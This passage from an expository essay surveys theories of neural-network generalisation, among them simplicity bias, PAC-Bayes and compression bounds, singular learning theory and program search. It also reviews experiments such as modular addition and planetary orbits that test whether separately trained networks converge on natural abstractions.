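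There is also a proof for the simplest networks, perceptrons, which are linear classifiers. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) shows that a perceptron with random weights and a threshold of zero is equally likely to produce each possible number of yes answers. With seven binary inputs, that number can be anything from 0 to 127, so each has probability 1/128. Only one function answers no to everything, so it has the full 1/128, while all the functions that answer yes to half the input combinations share 1/128.

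Neither the sampling nor the proof involves any training. *Neural Redshift* (2024) similarly reports that common architectures favour functions that vary slowly with their input, even without gradient descent.

### A guarantee from the network's own preferences

Valle Pérez and colleagues turned this bias into a bound on the true error. Let *P*(*U*) be the probability that random parameters happen to fit all *m* training labels. Suppose that training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their probability under random parameters. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected true error ε satisfies

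−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/*P*(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)) / (*m* − 1).

This is related to the weighted bound, with weights that come from the untrained network. They estimated *P*(*U*) using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. They then trained real networks on 10,000 images to separate five categories from the other five. One network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image, and the other was fully connected. The table gives percentages.

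| Images | Convolutional: true error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: true error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bound of 13.4 per cent implies that random parameters would fit all 10,000 digit labels with a probability of roughly 10^−620, far higher than the probability of about 10^−3,010 for coin tosses. As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels, both the bounds and the true errors rose.

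On CIFAR-10 the bounds are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they guarantee very little. They also depend on the unproved assumption about training. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption on the seven-input network with two variants of the usual training method and found close agreement, but thought it needed much more testing.

### Weakening the bias

A network could be biased towards simple functions yet generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven yes-or-no inputs. Each unit applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, to its total input. In such networks, larger random starting weights weaken the bias.

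Each network trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. Since 2^64 functions fit any such training set, a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased network did much better than chance and significantly better than the weakly biased one. Both networks did poorly on very complex functions.

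The weakly biased network still had a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times more often than the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−α*K*), their total probability is proportional to

2^*K* × 2^(−α*K*) = 2^((1−α)*K*).

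When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the bias weakens only slightly, to an α of 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

Training then removes the functions that do not fit. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *m* random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. For 64 examples, this is about one in 850 if ε is 10 per cent, and about one in 10^19 if it is 50 per cent. Mingard and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by the frequencies from untrained networks, and the result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned.

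They also compared this soft preference with a hard limit, by discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the correct function. For the learner with no preferences, raising the limit further increased the error in proportion, as expected from the bound for finite classes. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it seldom learned the extra functions, so in this small system, at least, its preference had much the same effect as restricting it to a small class.

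On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers again led to worse generalisation. But Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the corresponding predictions for networks of this size. Larger starting weights may also harm learning in ways unrelated to simplicity, so the image experiments are weaker evidence than the Boolean ones.

Not all networks have a simplicity bias. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, drew 10,000 random networks of each of several kinds. When the units were ReLUs, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, over 10 per cent of the networks computed the same function. With a different kind of unit and large enough weights, no function appeared twice. Networks in common use may therefore have the bias partly because people kept the designs that worked. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity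 Bias?* (2025) adds that the bias can be a handicap, for example when a network has to reproduce sharp edges in an image.

### Simple functions and natural ones

Louis stresses that simplicity bias helps only if the correct function is simple. He cites work by Stefano Spigler and colleagues, who found that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Natural abstractions could be one reason for such simplicity. If a few summaries are enough to predict most of what matters, many useful functions will have short descriptions.

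But a function can be simple without using any concept that people would recognise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Across several architectures, the networks relied only on the simplest feature. When each image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the networks used the digit alone, so they never had to learn what distinguishes the objects in the photographs.

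*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has gone unsolved for decades probably depends on superficial features of the training data and misses the subtler properties that define the concept. A network that learns such a solution can do well on held-out images from the same source as its training data but fail on images from elsewhere.

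The measure of simplicity also depends on how the inputs are described. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studies simplified networks that correspond exactly to logical formulas of a standard form, such as "(hot and noisy) or (worn and not hot)". Random parameters are more likely to produce functions with short formulas. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, strengthens this preference and improves generalisation. This is close to what the argument from natural abstractions needs, because it limits how a network combines its concepts. But "hot" and "noisy" are already inputs, so the result does not explain how a network would learn such concepts from millions of pixels.

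### Simplicity from the laws of physics

A simplicity bias in the network does not explain why so many real tasks have simple solutions. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick proposed an explanation in their 2017 paper *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* In Louis's summary, they argue that the laws of physics typically select mathematically simple functions, which are easy to learn.

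In statistical physics, the probability of a configuration *x* is proportional to e^(−*H*(*x*)), where the Hamiltonian *H* gives the configuration's energy. If each category of data came from a process with its own Hamiltonian, a network could classify *x* by computing and comparing these energies. Lin and colleagues observe that the Hamiltonians physicists use are usually polynomials of low degree, that most interactions are between neighbours, and that the same law often applies at every location.

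Each property reduces how many numbers are needed to specify *H*. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, an arbitrary function needs 2^1,000 numbers, one for each configuration. If *H* contains only single variables and products of pairs, 500,501 are enough. If the variables also form a line and only neighbours interact, this falls to 2,000. If the same rule applies everywhere along the line, only three are needed.

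Lin and colleagues also give a reason for using many layers. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2^*n* units to multiply *n* numbers, but a deep network can multiply them in pairs with about 4*n*. For 20 numbers, that is about a million units compared with 80. Many natural processes also happen in stages, which a deep network can mirror.

Of the theories in this section, this is the closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it attributes the functions' simplicity to the world. Local interactions also matter in Wentworth's argument, because they mean that information travelling between distant parts of a system must pass through everything in between. But a simple energy function is not the same as a short list of concepts. This theory also works best for physical systems whose Hamiltonians are known. Nobody has written one down for photographs of cats, and the label "cat"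 depends on how people classify animals as well as on physics.

### Building functions from small parts

In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on physics. He calls a function compositionally sparse if it can be built by combining parts that each take only a few inputs, however many inputs the whole function has.

To see why this matters, consider storing a function of *n* variables as a table. If we divide each variable into ten steps, the table needs 10^*n* entries. More generally, the number of parameters *N* needed to approximate a function to within ε typically grows as

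*N* ∝ ε^(−*n*/*s*),

where *s* measures how smooth the function is. Poggio's example has 1,000 variables, an error of 0.1 and a smoothness of 1, which requires about 10^1,000 parameters. If each part takes at most *k* inputs, a network with a matching structure needs only

*N* ∝ ε^(−*k*/*s*).

With *k* = 2, each part needs about 100 parameters. A function of 1,000 variables can be built from 999 such parts, so the total is about 100,000 parameters, ignoring constants and how errors in the parts accumulate.

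Sparse connections also improve the guarantees for generalisation. Poggio cites a bound by Tomer Galanti and colleagues that is much tighter for sparsely connected networks than standard bounds are for dense ones. He predicts that one can remove most of the weights from certain layers of transformers without losing much accuracy, and he mentions reports that some language models still work with up to 99 per cent of their weights removed. Such results would be evidence that the learned functions are sparse, but not that different networks divide them into the same parts.

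The main difficulty is that compositional sparsity excludes very little. According to a theorem that Poggio summarises, every efficiently computable function has a compositionally sparse representation, because a computer works in small steps that each handle only a few bits. (A function is efficiently computable if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the input's length.) Since almost every function we could ever compute satisfies this condition, it can't explain why networks learn one of those functions rather than another.

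A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, or gates. Circuits with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates can express at most about e^18,000 functions, and with 50,000 examples the bound for finite classes limits the gap to 0.42. For a million gates the limit is about 17, which is useless. So sparsity helps only if the number of parts is also limited. Poggio's formal definition limits this number by fixing the number of layers. With ten layers of two-input parts, the output can depend on at most 1,024 inputs. But the theorem about efficient computation allows the number of layers to grow with the input, which removes the restriction that would keep the class small.

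Encryption, for example, is sparse in the broad sense, because a computer that has the key can scramble a message quickly through a series of small steps. But good ciphers are designed so that nobody can learn the scrambling from examples of messages and their encrypted versions. The intermediate steps of a cipher are meaningless to an observer, so a function can have many small parts without any natural ones. Poggio's claim about learnability applies only when the data reveal the relationships within each part. He also notes that gradient descent often needs a large, dense network to find a sparse solution.

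### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that this redundancy is why networks generalise. If we can change a network's parameters in many directions without changing its output, the network has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests.

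For example, suppose two models each have parameters *a* and *b* between −1 and 1, and the correct prediction is always zero. The first model takes two independent inputs, *x* and *z*, and predicts *ax* + *bz*. With suitably scaled inputs, its average squared error is *a*² + *b*², so it is perfect only when *a* = *b* = 0. The second model takes one input and predicts *abx*. Its error is *a*²*b*², so it is perfect whenever either parameter is zero. Its perfect settings form a cross whose centre is a singularity, a point where the set has no single direction.

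Now consider the settings whose error is below some small number *t*. For the first model they form a disc with an area of π*t*. For the second they form a thickened cross with an area of

4√*t* (1 + ½ ln(1/*t*)).

If *t* is 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008 per cent of all settings and the cross covers 5.6 per cent. A randomly chosen setting is therefore about 700 times more likely to be good in the second model than in the first.

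The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly this area shrinks. For small *t*, the area is roughly proportional to *t*^λ (ln(1/*t*))^(*m*−1), where *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and *m* = 2. In ordinary models such as the first, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller in models with redundant parameters.

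The coefficient enters the theory through the Bayesian free energy. A Bayesian learner gives every setting a prior weight and then adjusts the weights according to how well the settings predict the data. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole model, averaged over its settings, assigned to the data, so a lower value is better. After *n* examples, it is approximately

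*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n*,

where *L* is the average loss of the best setting. The last two terms come from the area just described. After *n* examples, the settings that remain plausible are those with an excess loss of about 1/*n* or less, so the model pays a penalty for the share of settings it has to rule out. With 10,000 examples, this penalty is about 9.2 for the first model and 2.4 for the second, apart from constants.

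Each additional example increases the λ ln *n* term by about λ/*n*, which is also the leading term in the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data. Halving λ therefore roughly halves that loss, even if the number of parameters stays the same.

The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region of settings has an average loss 0.01 higher than another, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 10. The Bayesian learner gives more probability to the simpler region until 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*, at about 9,100 examples, and then to the more accurate one. In neural networks, a region can be simpler because, for example, a unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights make no difference.

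### Does it explain generalisation?

The essay reports that experimenters have observed the predicted switches in toy models. But the learning coefficient is very hard to calculate for realistic networks, and when the essay was written theorists were still working on networks with a single layer. The largest doubt raised in the essay is about training, because the theory describes a Bayesian learner that averages over all settings, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them. The work on simplicity bias gives some support for treating the two as similar. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which gradient descent found functions with roughly the probabilities that a Bayesian learner would give them. But Mingard's thesis also studies networks for which this approximation fails.

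The essay raises two other difficulties. First, the basic theory assumes that some setting of the network is exactly right, which never happens with real data. The essay describes dropping this assumption as not too difficult for some models but unexplored for others. Second, the generalisation error in the theory's theorems differs from the error that practitioners measure on a test set, though the essay gives an optimistic view of connecting the two.

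A more basic objection is that the theory explains which functions a given set of parameters favours, but not why networks favour functions that suit real data. The two-parameter example shows this too. If we change the second model to predict (1 + *ab*)*x*, the cross moves from the prediction zero to the prediction *x*, which becomes the function that the learner finds most easily. Yet nothing in the theory makes *x* a better description of the world than zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar criticism of earlier explanations, which held that networks generalise because training finds broad, flat regions of low loss. They argued that such explanations leave open why some solutions occupy so much more space than others.

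A defender can reply that the theory was meant to replace a misleading count of parameters with the right measure of complexity, not to describe the world, and that other work can explain why real data have solutions with a low λ. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory only one part of an explanation. The theory also gives no reason to expect the favoured functions to use natural abstractions. A low learning coefficient means that many parameter settings perform nearly as well, whether the network is recognising a cat or responding to one coloured pixel.

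### Compression bounds for large models

The theories so far try to explain why training might favour simple functions. Compression bounds, like the one for CIFAR-10 described earlier, don't need such an explanation because they use the measured simplicity of a trained network. If a network compresses to *C* bits, the weighted bound limits the gap to about √(*C* ln 2 / 2*n*), ignoring a small term for the confidence level. With 50,000 photographs, the network must compress to about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes, to limit the gap to 10 percentage points.

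Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word), are far larger, but so are their training sets. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, the largest of which had nearly a billion parameters. They restricted training to a small number of directions so that the result would compress well. For a model with 124 million parameters, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens. The guarantee is meaningful but weak, and models compressed this severely produce poor text.

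Those bounds counted each document as one example. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count each token instead. For a training set of eight million documents containing nine billion tokens and a limit of 10 percentage points, the formula allows a file of about 29 kilobytes if we count documents and 32 megabytes if we count tokens. This gave them non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

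Even a model of that size can have a useful bound. If each parameter takes two bits, the whole model takes 140 billion bits, and with a trillion training tokens the formula limits the gap to about 22 percentage points. The class of all such models is enormous, but it is small compared with the amount of data. The guarantee is narrower than usual, however, because it covers other tokens that might have followed the passages in the training set, not entirely new documents.

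These results show that some very large networks are simple enough to generalise, but they reveal little about what the networks have learned. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models favoured simple sequences even with random parameters. This suggests that the preference for simplicity may be quite general. A random network has learned no concepts from the world, so its preference for simple sequences can't come from natural abstractions.

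### Deep learning as program search

A program is a natural way to describe a function briefly, so training a network might resemble searching for a short program. The ideal version of this search uses the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. A learner with this prior gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so a program that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. If a program of *K* bits generates the true probabilities for a sequence of zeros and ones, the learner's total expected squared error is at most (*K* ln 2)/2, however long the sequence is. For a program of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 347. Since the total is limited, the errors must eventually become small.

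No computer can carry out this procedure, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. According to the program-search account as of 2026, deep learning is a practical substitute. On this view, gradient descent finds compact procedures built from reusable parts, and networks generalise because the same procedures apply to new inputs.

Its best evidence comes from tracing how particular networks compute their answers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They found units that responded to dogs' heads and received strong connections from units that responded to eyes, snouts and fur. A car detector combined detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Simple detectors for edges and curves contributed to many different objects, much as a program calls the same subroutine from several places.

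A preference for short programs would lead to such sharing because shared detectors take fewer bits to specify. Suppose, with invented numbers, a network recognises 1,000 kinds of object, each from ten parts, and a detector for one part takes 1,000 bits. Separate detectors for every object would take 10 million bits. If all the objects draw on the same 500 parts, the detectors take 500,000 bits and listing each object's parts takes another 90,000, which makes the shared version about 17 times shorter.

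This makes program search more favourable to natural abstractions than the other forms of simplicity bias. A short program for many tasks has to reuse its parts, and parts that are useful for many tasks could plausibly be concepts such as "eye" or "wheel". But the program is short because a single network shares parts across its own tasks. Another network's program could be just as short with a different set of 500 parts, unless the structure of the images made one set clearly better than the rest.

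The account is also less precise than the others. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a program inside a network, whose computations mix thousands of numbers at each step. Nobody has shown that gradient descent prefers short programs in general. Nobody has shown how it would find them either, since it makes small changes to numbers, while most searches for programs compare separate candidates. Researchers also tend to report the parts of networks they can understand, so the published examples may make networks look more orderly than they are.

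### The same function from different concepts

All of these theories could be true even if no two networks shared a concept. Suppose a gear is faulty when it is hot or noisy, but not both. One network could compute this from two internal features, "hot or noisy" and "hot and noisy", and output yes when the first is present and the second is absent. Another could use "hot but quiet" and "noisy but cool", and output yes when either is present. Both networks give the same output for every gear, so they have identical training errors, true errors and generalisation gaps, and no measurement of how well they generalise could reveal that they use different concepts.

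Good generalisation therefore doesn't favour the natural abstraction hypothesis over its rivals. A simplicity bias combined with simple data would also produce it, as would a compact program whose parts were unique to one network. The hypothesis adds a claim about what happens inside networks. Testing that claim requires evidence about their internals, or about how they behave when features that usually occur together no longer do.

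Convergence alone would not show that networks learn natural abstractions either. If every network prefers the simplest feature that fits, separately trained networks will often agree on that feature, whether or not it usefully summarises anything. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained agreed in this way when they used the digit and ignored the photograph. To distinguish natural abstractions from merely simple features, experimenters need tasks where the two differ and where they know in advance which concepts a network could use.

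## Experiments on small tasks with known solutions

Wentworth has run two informal experiments to see whether separately trained networks share concepts. In the first, he trained a simple network to recognise MNIST digits, then calculated which small changes to the training images would shift the network's parameters in the directions its loss is most sensitive to. He hoped these changes would correspond to features and carry over to a second network, but a handful of images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results. In the second experiment, he studied how small changes to the inputs of an image-generating network altered its pictures. He says this worked much better, but he calls the testing rough, and it revealed little about the network's internals.

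He meant these trials to test convergence, but they are weak evidence about it. Two networks that label every training image correctly behave alike on those images, so they may also respond alike to small changes, even if they use different concepts. No one has a list of the right concepts for recognising digits, either.

Small artificial tasks can supply such a list. The experimenter knows the correct output for every input, and often knows from mathematics or physics which internal variables would produce it. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times from different random weights. But people designed the structure of these tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often natural data have a structure that networks can find.

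### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on this task and found that it used trigonometry. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) restates the method. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency.

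1. The network converts the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which place it on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines these numbers into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). For example, the first equals cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because they wrap around the circle and land in the right place. One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a small margin. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is one too high scores 0.9985. With *k* = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The trained networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies.

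There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 different frequencies. Networks that use different frequencies internally still compute the same function if all their answers are correct, so they would count as one function in the bound for finite classes.

Networks don't use this method at first. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks, trained with a penalty on large weights, first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones, then suddenly generalised much later, a pattern known as grokking. The architecture and data were the same throughout, so the functions that training selects can also depend on how long it lasts. This complicates the premise that real data confine a network to a small class of functions.

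### Choosing from a list of solutions

When the modulus is prime, differences in the frequencies that two networks use don't mean much, because renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other. Chughtai and colleagues also studied tasks where the alternatives differ by more than a renumbering. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a collection of operations where any two combine into one in the collection and each can be undone by one in the collection. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

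Mathematicians can replace each operation in a group with a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. They call such a set of matrices a representation, a different sense of the word from a network's pattern of activity. Every finite group has a limited list of irreducible representations, which combine to form all the others. For addition modulo 113, these include a set of rotation matrices for each frequency.

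Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks turn both inputs into matrices and multiply them. In their account, the network scores each possible answer by multiplying this product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries of the result. The score is highest for the correct answer, because the result is then the identity matrix.

Researchers found two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations in one network trained on rearrangements of five objects. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices and can identify the answer on its own. Together they accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and using only that part of the scores reduced the loss on new examples by 70 per cent. Removing the products of the standard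 matrices from the network's activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained 50 networks with the same architecture and task but different random seeds. Most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned one or more of three others, and none learned the 6-by-6 representation. The networks also learned representations in different orders, though they usually learned sign early. In the network they studied most closely, sign appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and standard after about 50,000.

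Chughtai and colleagues also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same family of solutions throughout. They conclude that "weak universality" holds, because every network uses solutions from this family, but "strong universality" fails, because networks differ in which ones they use. This closely matches the claim by Chan, Lang and Jenner that learners use subsets of the same roughly discrete set of abstractions, but it counts against the stronger idea that similar learners end up with the same subset.

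Part of this agreement was guaranteed. Any list of 120 numbers, one for each rearrangement, is a sum of pieces that belong to the irreducible representations, so whatever a network learned would have used some of them. It is more informative that the network used so few. The numbers encoding its inputs could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, all belonging to the two representations it had learned.

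### Two algorithms or one?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second method for modular addition. They call the first method the Clock because it adds angles, as if turning a clock's hand. The second, the Pizza, averages the two inputs' positions on the circle.

A clock face with 12 hours shows how averaging can work. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only needs to compute which line the midpoint is on, not which side of the centre. The method fails for opposite hours such as 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network needs another frequency for these pairs.

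The Clock has to multiply its inputs together. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLUs because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Which method a network learned seemed to depend on its training settings, and some networks contained both.

The explanation for other groups also came into question. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount that in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and found that the networks used cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} divide the numbers 0 to 5, under addition modulo 6, by their remainder after division by 3. The two teams had inferred different algorithms from the same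 kind of network, so it can be hard to establish which concepts a network uses even on a task with a known answer.

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these methods are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90. If it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets. When the modulus is prime there are no useful cosets, but a unit in the network can still respond to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Several such sets together single out the answer.

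This account makes testable predictions. One of its theorems shows that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 113, six random frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score, with 95 per cent probability. For a modulus of one million, 14 are enough. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in trained networks of several types. In many settings they could also replace the activity of individual units with fitted waves without reducing the network's accuracy.

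Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs learn all the available frequencies. With another layer or a trainable encoding, they learn only a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They examined only modular addition themselves, relied on Stander's work for permutations, and did not test the groups in between.

Whether these results count as convergence depends on how much detail we ignore. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to programs that carry out the same search using different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but any two correct methods are the same if we describe them loosely enough, since both add. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim. They group all the units that encode one frequency and study the shape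 of their joint activity. Across hundreds of circuits, they conclude that the networks associated with the Clock and the Pizza have equivalent shapes and use the same algorithm. If so, the earlier disagreement came partly from examining units one at a time.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Modular addition involves nothing like the everyday objects that the natural abstraction hypothesis is about. Planetary motion is closer, because physicists know which few quantities determine what happens next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

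They then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. A network's assumptions affect how it extrapolates from a few examples, so they created 100 small tasks in which the correct output was a simple function of the Newtonian state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on each task, a network that relied on this state should make similar predictions for similar states. This network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

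In a second test, the network had to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as its input.

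The network may have lacked some of the information it needed. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, yet the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. In principle the sun's slight movement reveals the mass. But Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 of the Earth-sun distance, and the network received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 of that distance. This could explain some of the errors, but not why distance is missing from the formulas. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even if none fits well, so the five formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network had five separate laws.

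If force is the relevant abstraction, this experiment is a counterexample to the premise that training leads networks to functions of natural abstractions, because the network predicted new orbits almost perfectly without using force in a consistent way. It also shows that a network can generalise well on one task without having concepts it can use on another.

### Kepler's description and Newton's

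Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the problem was how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even in the trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its symbol had an *R*² of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, the network could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

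They trained new networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up when the network predicted many steps ahead. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how accurately a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, could recover two kinds of quantity.

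| Positions visible to the network | Force: *R*² | Shape of the orbit: *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict a planet's path, because they give its position and approximate velocity. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler's laws suggest. Networks given more positions made more accurate long-range predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

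Liu and colleagues show that a network's design can determine which of two good descriptions it learns, which counts against convergence across a wide variety of learners. But both descriptions appear in any physics textbook, so the result hardly shows that networks form arbitrary concepts. Which description is more natural depends on what one compares. Two stretches of one orbit share an ellipse, and a few accurate positions on either stretch are enough to determine its size, shape and orientation, whereas the force changes along the orbit. The ellipse is therefore the better candidate for a natural latent between the two stretches, on Wentworth and Lorell's definition. Different solar systems, however, share the law of gravity.

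The reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. A probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses, and the experimenter has to know which quantity to look for. Vafa's test checks whether the network relies on the Newtonian state when it learns something new. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set of orbits, with a single time step between observations, while the original had two.

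### Learning only part of the board

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. They trained five types of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal at least about 90 per cent of the time. But when the networks learned new tasks that depended only on the position of the pieces, they did not consistently treat lists of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of a possible 1 for treating identical boards alike, with or without the earlier training on moves. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.84 without that training and 0.62 with it.

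The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one type of network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The original task requires only that set at each step, even though two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

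This fits the general idea of abstraction, since the networks kept a summary suited to the predictions they had to make, but it fits less well with the claim that networks and people share concepts. A person would naturally describe the game by the position of the pieces, which is useful for many questions besides which moves are legal. Training on a single narrow task may do little to make a network learn that description. Networks that scored better on the test also did better on other new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

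### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on all the pixels draws a single picture of a skull. The activity of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds the image.

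The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. An algorithm varied the parents' networks and gradually added units and connections, without aiming for a particular image. Kumar and colleagues converted the resulting network into a standard layered form, gave a copy of it random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The copy's picture looks identical to the original.

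In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

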